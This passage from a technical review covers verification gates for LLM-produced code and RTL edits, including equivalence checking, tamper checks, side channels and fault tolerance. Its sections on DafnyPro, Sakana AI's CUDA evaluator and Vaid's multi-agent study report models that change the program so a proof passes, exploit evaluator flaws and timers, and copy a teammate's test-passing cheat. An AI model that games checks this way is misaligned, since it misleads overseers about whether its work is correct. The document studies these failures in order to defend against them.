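A proof is useful only if it is about the user's program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) found models producing proofs about different programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a program and a specification, and the model adds annotations, such as loop invariants, that help the verifier complete the proof. Because annotations belong in many places, earlier systems had the model reproduce the whole program with the annotations included.

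In one example, the program set `b := a+1` before a loop. The model proposed the invariant `a <= b <= n`, which is false at the start if `a` equals `n`, because `b` is then `n+1`. Instead of correcting the invariant to allow for that case, the model changed the first line to `b := a`, which avoided the problem but changed the program's behaviour.

DafnyPro checks for such changes before it runs the verifier. It uses Dafny's own parser to identify the annotations, removes them, and requires the rest to be identical to the original program. Banerjee and colleagues report that earlier, improvised checks missed corner cases. Improvised text processing had also removed annotations incorrectly from 70 of the 782 starting programs in DafnyBench, the main benchmark, so those programs did not compile. They don't report how often models altered the code. They used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are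 old now, but the check works the same way for any model.

An RTL optimizer can't require identical code, because its purpose is to change the code. As in ChipArc, the controller can instead reject changes to any file outside the model's list. DafnyPro's approach applies directly when a model writes helper statements for a difficult hardware proof. The model can safely add `assert` statements, which the checker has to prove, but it must not be able to add `assume` statements, which the checker takes as true, because a false one could make almost any edit pass.

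### Exploiting the evaluator

A model may also exploit a weakness in the program that scores the code, rather than change the code's meaning. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that rewrote machine-learning operations as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on NVIDIA's graphics processors. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outsiders could not confirm them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a later company statement saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

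Sakana AI strengthened its evaluator and later measured how much such weaknesses can inflate speedups. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard benchmark for CUDA kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but only 1.49 times without the tasks that had exploitable flaws. Some kernels had appeared to be 50 to 120 times as fast. KernelBench had tested each kernel on a single input configuration, so the researchers built a replacement that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways.

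Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that new exploits appear after the benchmark's developers fix the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. The developers had seen kernels that did no work yet appeared correct, and others that made the timer record too short a time. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes measuring this problem by scoring the final programs on realistic tasks that the agent could not use during its search. A large gap between that score and the evaluator's score suggests that the agent has learned to satisfy the evaluator.

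RTL pipelines with a formal check are harder to fool in this way, because a proof over all legal inputs leaves no untested inputs to exploit. They still need to protect the files and programs around the proof, as Xiong and colleagues do by isolating the evaluator from both models. The controller should also record a digest of the exact file that the checker proved and allow synthesis only of a file with that digest. Otherwise, a late change, even simple reformatting, could reach the chip unchecked.

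### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share a record of past work, one agent's successful exploit can become an example for the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to report a task it could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

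OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. With one extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. When the shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the reviewed code still cheated. Agents may have used the rejected entry as a working example of how to pass the test. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

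These results matter for systems such as ChipArc, whose agents share records of successful and failed repairs. An optimization prompt also tends to state the acceptance rule, much like the sentence Vaid tested. But the experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. And code that gives special answers to a few test inputs would fail an equivalence check, unless the constraints limited the check to those inputs.

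Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. An RTL pipeline could apply this by recording an edit as a success in the shared record only after a full proof under protected settings. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid leaves that for future research.

### Checking the assembled design

Even if every block is proved equivalent separately, the combined design can still be wrong. Many blocks have adjustable parameters, so a pipeline might prove an edit equivalent at a width of 8 bits when the chip uses the block at 16. Two agents might edit neighbouring blocks assuming different versions of the interface. A block's check might also allow extra delay that a neighbouring block can't tolerate.

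Experience with software proofs suggests that such problems are common. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) quotes members of the team that verified seL4, an operating-system kernel. They had hoped to divide the proof into parts with small, fixed interfaces, but found that interfaces are "rarely small or stable". When one feature was later added to the kernel, repairing the proofs took about a person-year.

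Published RTL experiments often avoid the issue of assembling edited modules. Cuyckens and colleagues, for example, optimized single, self-contained modules of a few hundred to a few thousand lines. AutoGate, however, works on larger designs and checks again after merging its edited modules.

The safest final step is to compare the whole edited design with the original, without the constraints needed to check individual blocks. If the design is too large for this, the pipeline has to prove each block equivalent in every configuration the chip uses, and prove that the neighbouring blocks satisfy each assumption used in the proof.

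### What tools can secure and what people must decide

Fixed tools can do much of the work for all four premises, but each also depends on decisions that somebody has to make:

| Premise | What fixed tools can do | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound and reads the code as synthesis does | Run a second checker, test a certificate, compare the netlist with the original | Which tools to trust and how to treat undefined values |
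| The settings are right | Find contradictory constraints and unapproved black boxes, test assumptions on neighbouring blocks | Which inputs, resets and clock patterns the circuit will meet |
| Nobody altered what was checked | Block access to protected files, compare digests, parse the code for forbidden changes | Which files to protect and who may change them |
| The assembled design was checked | Compare complete designs, prove the assumptions between blocks | Where to divide the design and which configurations matter |

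Protection against tampering is the easiest to automate, because a program can check whether a file has changed. The settings depend most on people. If the RTL that drives `start` is available, a tool may be able to prove that `start` never carries a two-cycle pulse. If the signal comes from software that nobody has written yet, or from another company's chip, an engineer has to find out what that source may send and write the constraint to match.

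## What equivalence to the original leaves open

Even if the checker is sound, its settings are right, and it has fully proved the edit equivalent to the original, the edited circuit can still be wrong if the original was wrong. It can also be worse than the original in ways that don't affect its outputs.

### When the original is wrong

Suppose the lookup-table circuit should store 10 + 3 × `sel`, but an engineer typed `10 + sel*2` in the original. If a model proposes an edit with the correct table, the equivalence check finds a counterexample at `sel` = 1, where the original stores 12 and the edit stores 13. The gate rejects the correction but still accepts smaller circuits that reproduce the mistake.

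The counterexample is still useful because someone can look up which of the two answers is right. Farrag examined 195 cases in which a model had rejected a Python program labelled correct and proposed a fix. In 117 of them, the fix behaved differently from the program. Where both gave an answer to a valid input and the answers differed, the written requirement usually supported the fix. An RTL pipeline could therefore keep rejected edits in which the model reports a bug in the original, so that an engineer can compare the counterexample with the specification. The model itself shouldn't edit the reference, as *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* warns.

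A repair or a new feature has to behave differently from the original, so the pipeline needs another reference to check it against. *Spec-Driven Hardware Evolution via Executable Contract Refinement and Proof-Guided RTL Update* (2026) uses an executable contract that describes the next version. Once the contract is approved, the system automatically plans the change, updates the RTL and validates it. Validation would not catch a mistake in the contract, just as equivalence checking in an optimization pipeline does not catch a mistake in the original.

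### A C model as the reference

Chip companies often describe a calculation in C or C++ before anyone writes the RTL. *FormalRTL* uses such a model as the reference for RTL that does not exist yet:

1. A compiler works out which C functions depend on which, and the system starts with those that depend on nothing else.
2. For each function, GPT-5 writes a Verilog module and a harness, which gives both versions the same inputs and asserts that their outputs match.
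3. An academic checker, hw-cbmc, compares the two and returns a counterexample if they differ.
4. A debugging agent repairs the module, with up to 20 attempts.

The researchers tried this on arithmetic for 16-bit floating-point numbers and for HiFloat8, an 8-bit format used in an AI chip. They ran each of 23 modules 20 times. The modules averaged between 24 and 421 lines of RTL, and the largest complete design had about 1,130. Depending on the module, first drafts passed the check in 5% to 95% of runs, which rose to 70% to 100% after repair. Fifteen modules then passed in every run. The lowest rate, 70%, was for a HiFloat8 adder that spreads its work over several clock cycles. The version of that adder without registers passed every time.

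The success rates for single modules are higher than the chance of completing a whole design. Two parts of the 16-bit adder succeeded in 85% and 95% of runs, so the chance of getting both is about 81%. Dividing the work was still much better than having the model write and debug the whole adder at once, which never succeeded with a comparable number of repair attempts.

The proved designs were larger and slower than those of engineers:

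| Multiplier | Area, FormalRTL (µm²) | Area, engineer (µm²) | Delay, FormalRTL (ns) | Delay, engineer (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFloat8 | 1,015 | 743 | 3.29 | 1.78 |
| 16-bit | 1,629 | 1,343 | 3.54 | 2.50 |

A proved but slow design is still a good starting point for an optimization pipeline. The reference and the harness are weaker points. The researchers wrote the C models for HiFloat8 by hand, so a mistake in them would carry over into the RTL and still pass the equivalence check. The language model writes the harness, including the number of clock cycles to wait before comparing results. An engineer should review that file, or a fixed template should generate it.

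### Separate verdicts for a repair

A repaired design has to meet several requirements, and a single pass rate can hide which of them anyone checked. *REFORGE* describes a system that repairs faulty RTL and records a separate result for each:

| Requirement | How the system checks it |
|---|---|
| The bug is gone | Runs the testbench, then compares the repair with a correct design |
| Other behaviour is unchanged | Compares the repair with the faulty design where that design was already right |
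| The repair is secure | Scans for known weaknesses before and after |
| The cost is acceptable | Requires area, delay and power within 20% of a valid reference |

Each functional result is labelled "verified", "bounded" (with a number of cycles), "unchecked" or "failed". The bugs come from a benchmark, so a correct design is available, but it is not given to the model. A team repairing its own code would normally have no correct design and would need a specification or a software model instead.

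The researchers collected 629 repairs from three language models. The number that qualified fell sharply as they asked for more evidence:

| Evidence required | Repairs that qualify |
|---|---|
| The code compiles | 629 |
| It also passes the tests and keeps other behaviour | 430 |
| It also has an unbounded proof of equivalence to the correct design | 140 |
| It also passes the security and cost checks that apply | 109 |

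Counting every repair that passed the tests would give 3.9 times as many successes as requiring all the evidence. Most of the repairs that dropped out had only a bounded proof, covering at most 20 cycles, and some had no valid cost reference, so the gap doesn't show that three quarters of the tested repairs were wrong.

The other 199 repairs came from examples of security weaknesses. All of them passed the security check, but the system had no functional tests to run on them, so a repair could have passed by disabling the feature that contained the weakness. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.5, 90 security scans recorded 53 weaknesses fixed, 70 still present and 8 regressions.

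### Checking that nothing else changed

The original remains a good reference for everything a request leaves alone. Engineers already use it this way for "chicken bits", switches that turn off a risky late change. A Siemens blog post explains that with the change turned off, the new design should behave exactly like the old one, and that sequential equivalence checking can test this. KiranKumar and colleagues do the same for a new processor instruction by disabling it during the comparison. *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification*, by Feng, Chen and Li, lists removing a feature as another use of sequential equivalence checking.

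How much such a check covers depends on what it switches off. Suppose that someone asks for a `hold` input on the three-state controller, which should keep it in state 100, its second busy state, for as long as `hold` is 1. A model writes:

```verilog
s0 <= (s2 & ~hold) | (s0 & ~start & ~hold);
s1 <= s0 & start;
s2 <= s1 | (s2 & hold);
```

With `hold` fixed at 0, these lines match the original's, so the check passes. But the second `~hold` in the first line is a mistake. If `hold` is 1 while the controller is waiting and `start` is 0, all three bits become 0, and the controller never responds again.

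The request concerns only state 100, so the check should exclude only that case:

```verilog
assume (!(hold && s2));
```

Now `hold` may be 1 in the other two states, and the checker finds the fault. It still doesn't test the new behaviour in state 100, which needs its own property, such as "if `hold` is 1 in state 100, the next state is 100".

Similar methods exist for software. *DeepDiff* (2026) checks a patched program against the vulnerable original, because a security patch should preserve the program's other behaviour. *DiffTestGen* (2026) uses a language model to write tests on which the old and new versions of a Python project behave differently. A reviewer can then check whether the request called for those differences, although the tests may miss others.

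### Leaks through timing and power

Two programs can return the same results and still reveal different amounts about a secret. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, give an example in which a secret bit decides which of two numbers to return:

```c
// Branching version
if (bit) return x;
else     return y;

// Masking version
mask = create_bitmask(bit);   // all ones if bit is set, otherwise zero
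return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

The branching version runs different instructions depending on the bit, and an attacker may be able to detect which ones ran from the running time or from traces left in the processor. The masking version does the same work either way. A refinement checker such as Alive2 compares results, not running times, so it would accept a change from the masking version to the branching one.

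LLVM itself makes this kind of change. One of its passes replaces the masking pattern with an instruction to choose one of the values, which some processors then carry out with a branch. Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor. They found branches or other control flow that depended on a secret in 429 of 5,716 compiled programs, not counting leaks already present in the source code. Some were in HACL\*, a library whose source code had been formally proven free of such leaks. Not every case is exploitable, and the problem was less common on mainstream processors.

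An equivalence check can also accept an edit that leaves a secret in memory. A program may overwrite a key after using it, but if nothing reads that memory again, removing the overwrite doesn't change the result. *Binsec/Rel* (2022) reports that every tested version of two major compilers removed simple erasing loops at the higher optimization settings. A language model rewarded for speed could easily make the same edit.

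Ordinary sequential equivalence checking covers part of this problem in hardware. It compares outputs on every clock cycle, so an edit that makes a result arrive earlier for some keys than for others produces a counterexample. It doesn't check power consumption, which attackers can also use to recover a key. *PoSyn* (Srivastava, Miftah and colleagues, 2025) compares two netlists produced from the same RTL for AES encryption, one by ordinary synthesis and the other using cells chosen to make power consumption depend less on the key. An equivalence checker confirmed that the hardened netlist's function was unchanged. In simulated attacks, one standard method recovered the key in 65% of attempts on the ordinary netlist and 5% on the hardened one.

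A pipeline that optimizes power could make a design less secure. If an edit blocks a register's clock according to secret data, the power saved on each cycle may reveal something about that data. Chang and colleagues got their largest savings on an AES encryption circuit, and their rule for accepting edits doesn't check for such leaks. Their experiments don't show that the edits made the circuit less secure.

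The equivalence check can be extended to cover some of these properties. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) adds an artificial read of the erased memory so that the compiler has to keep the erasure. An RTL pipeline could similarly treat the register that holds a key as an extra output during the check. An edit that stops clearing the register would then fail the check. Power leakage needs a separate analysis because it depends on how the circuit computes its outputs. *Unsaid, Unsafe* (2026) notes that defences against side channels and faults typically need checks of the design's internals.

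### Fault tolerance, testing and readability

Radiation or a voltage disturbance can flip a bit in a register. A common protection is to keep three copies of the register and take a majority vote, so that a single flipped bit has no effect. Without a fault, the copies always agree and the extra logic does not change the output.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FT-Pilot*, used a language model to add this and cheaper protections to 14 designs. The hardened versions passed the original testbenches, though the researchers did not prove them equivalent. They then flipped bits at random times and counted how often the outputs were wrong:

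| Design | Area before (µm²) | Area after (µm²) | Wrong outputs before | Wrong outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state machine | 30 | 72 | 41.25% | 0% |
| UART (serial port) | 791 | 1,078 | 5.57% | 0.18% |
| I2C bus controller | 1,489 | 2,751 | 42.07% | 6.05% |
| RISC-V processor core | 25,604 | 35,788 | 6.20% | 1.46% |

A pipeline that minimizes area would favor edits that remove this hardening. Reverting the hardened state machine to the original would reduce its area by 58%, and an equivalence checker that assumes fault-free operation would accept the change. Treating the three copies as extra outputs would not help, because an edit could drive all three from a single register. The pipeline has to protect the hardening code from edits or repeat the fault tests on the final netlist. Synthesis needs the same care, since *A Fast Heuristic Algorithm for Redundancy Removal* (2015)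 notes that all commercial synthesis tools include an engine for removing redundant logic.

Redundant logic also makes a chip harder to test after manufacture. For example, `a | (a & b)` always equals `a`, so no input will reveal a defect that leaves the AND gate's output stuck at 0. In a circuit that votes among three copies of the same logic, a tester that sees only the voted result can't tell that one copy is broken, so the chip may leave the factory without the protection the extra copies were meant to provide. An edit can therefore make a circuit easier or harder to test without changing its function.

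Readability can change too. The lookup table is smaller than `10 + sel*3`, but it hides the formula. To change the 3 to a 5 later, an engineer must recalculate fifteen of the sixteen entries. A proof doesn't cover readability, so Efe and colleagues measured compression separately in their netlist-recovery experiments.

### The model's explanations

An equivalence checker ignores comments. A model might propose `assign busy = ~s0` for the controller and add the comment "same as `s1 | s2` in every state". The edit is correct, but the comment is wrong for some states the controller never enters. The comment does no harm unless someone trusts it and copies the line into a controller that can have two bits set.

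Explanations of bugs have the same status. FVDebug, a system the survey covers, diagnoses failures found by formal tools. Its explanations received a quality score of 0.956 on 38 cases, while its first patch passed in 71.1% of them. The two figures measure different things, and the quality score is itself an opinion because it came from another language model.

A tool can test many of these statements once someone makes them precise:

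| Statement by the model | Possible test |
|---|---|
| "Exactly one state bit is always 1" | Write it as an assertion and prove it |
| "The saving comes from sharing the adder" | Undo only that change and synthesize again |
| "This register never changes during a transfer" | Prove it, or look for a change in simulation |
| "The new code is easier to maintain" | None, so an engineer has to judge |

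Longer descriptions are harder to check. When a model rebuilds the RTL from a written specification, as in *SpecLoop*, a match with the original is good evidence that the specification contains the necessary information. But the specification could still be wrong or incomplete, because the model may ignore a false statement or correctly guess a missing detail.

ChipArc stores the model's explanation separately from the tool results, so an engineer who reads the record years later can see which statements have evidence behind them.

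### Relying on the system or on the model

The gate filters a model's edits but does not change the model. In Lu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek R1 got about 39% of its rewrites wrong, and an engineer who asked it for a similar rewrite in a chat window, without the gate, would face that error rate. A long list of accepted edits with no faults is a poor guide to the model's reliability, because the gate has already removed the failures.

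A team that has seen a model deliver only proved edits might trust its other answers too much, and this risk is greatest when no tool checks them. For example, the survey describes MARVEL, an agent system that looks for security weaknesses in chip designs. Of its 51 reports, 19 were real vulnerabilities, 14 were warnings and 18 were hallucinations.

One can object that this hardly matters, because people rely on the whole system rather than on the model inside it. If a compiler produces a correct program, its users don't need to know how often its search tried a bad option. The same should apply to a model if the pipeline catches all its mistakes.

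Once a result has been checked, the reliability of the language model that helped produce it doesn't matter. IC3-Evolve, another system in the survey, uses a language model to improve the search rules of a formal verification program. It accepts a change only if the modified program supports its answers with proofs that another tool can check or counterexamples that someone can replay. The finished program runs without the language model, so its users don't need to care how reliable the model was. The same applies to an optimized circuit, because the chip contains the accepted logic and not the model that proposed it.

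The objection is weaker when it comes to the system's usefulness, because usefulness depends on how often the model proposes an edit worth accepting. With the same checks and the fullest feedback, the REFORGE system delivered a checked repair for 20 of 21 bugs with GPT-5.5, 18 with Grok 4.6 and 13 with Claude Sonnet. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an average of 85% of single attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 passed the functional tests, compared with 48% with GLM-5.

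The objection fails for anything that the system passes on without checking. If an optimization tool returns a circuit proved equivalent to the original, with a paragraph explaining why it is now safer against power attacks, the user can rely on the system for the circuit's function but is relying on the model alone for the explanation.
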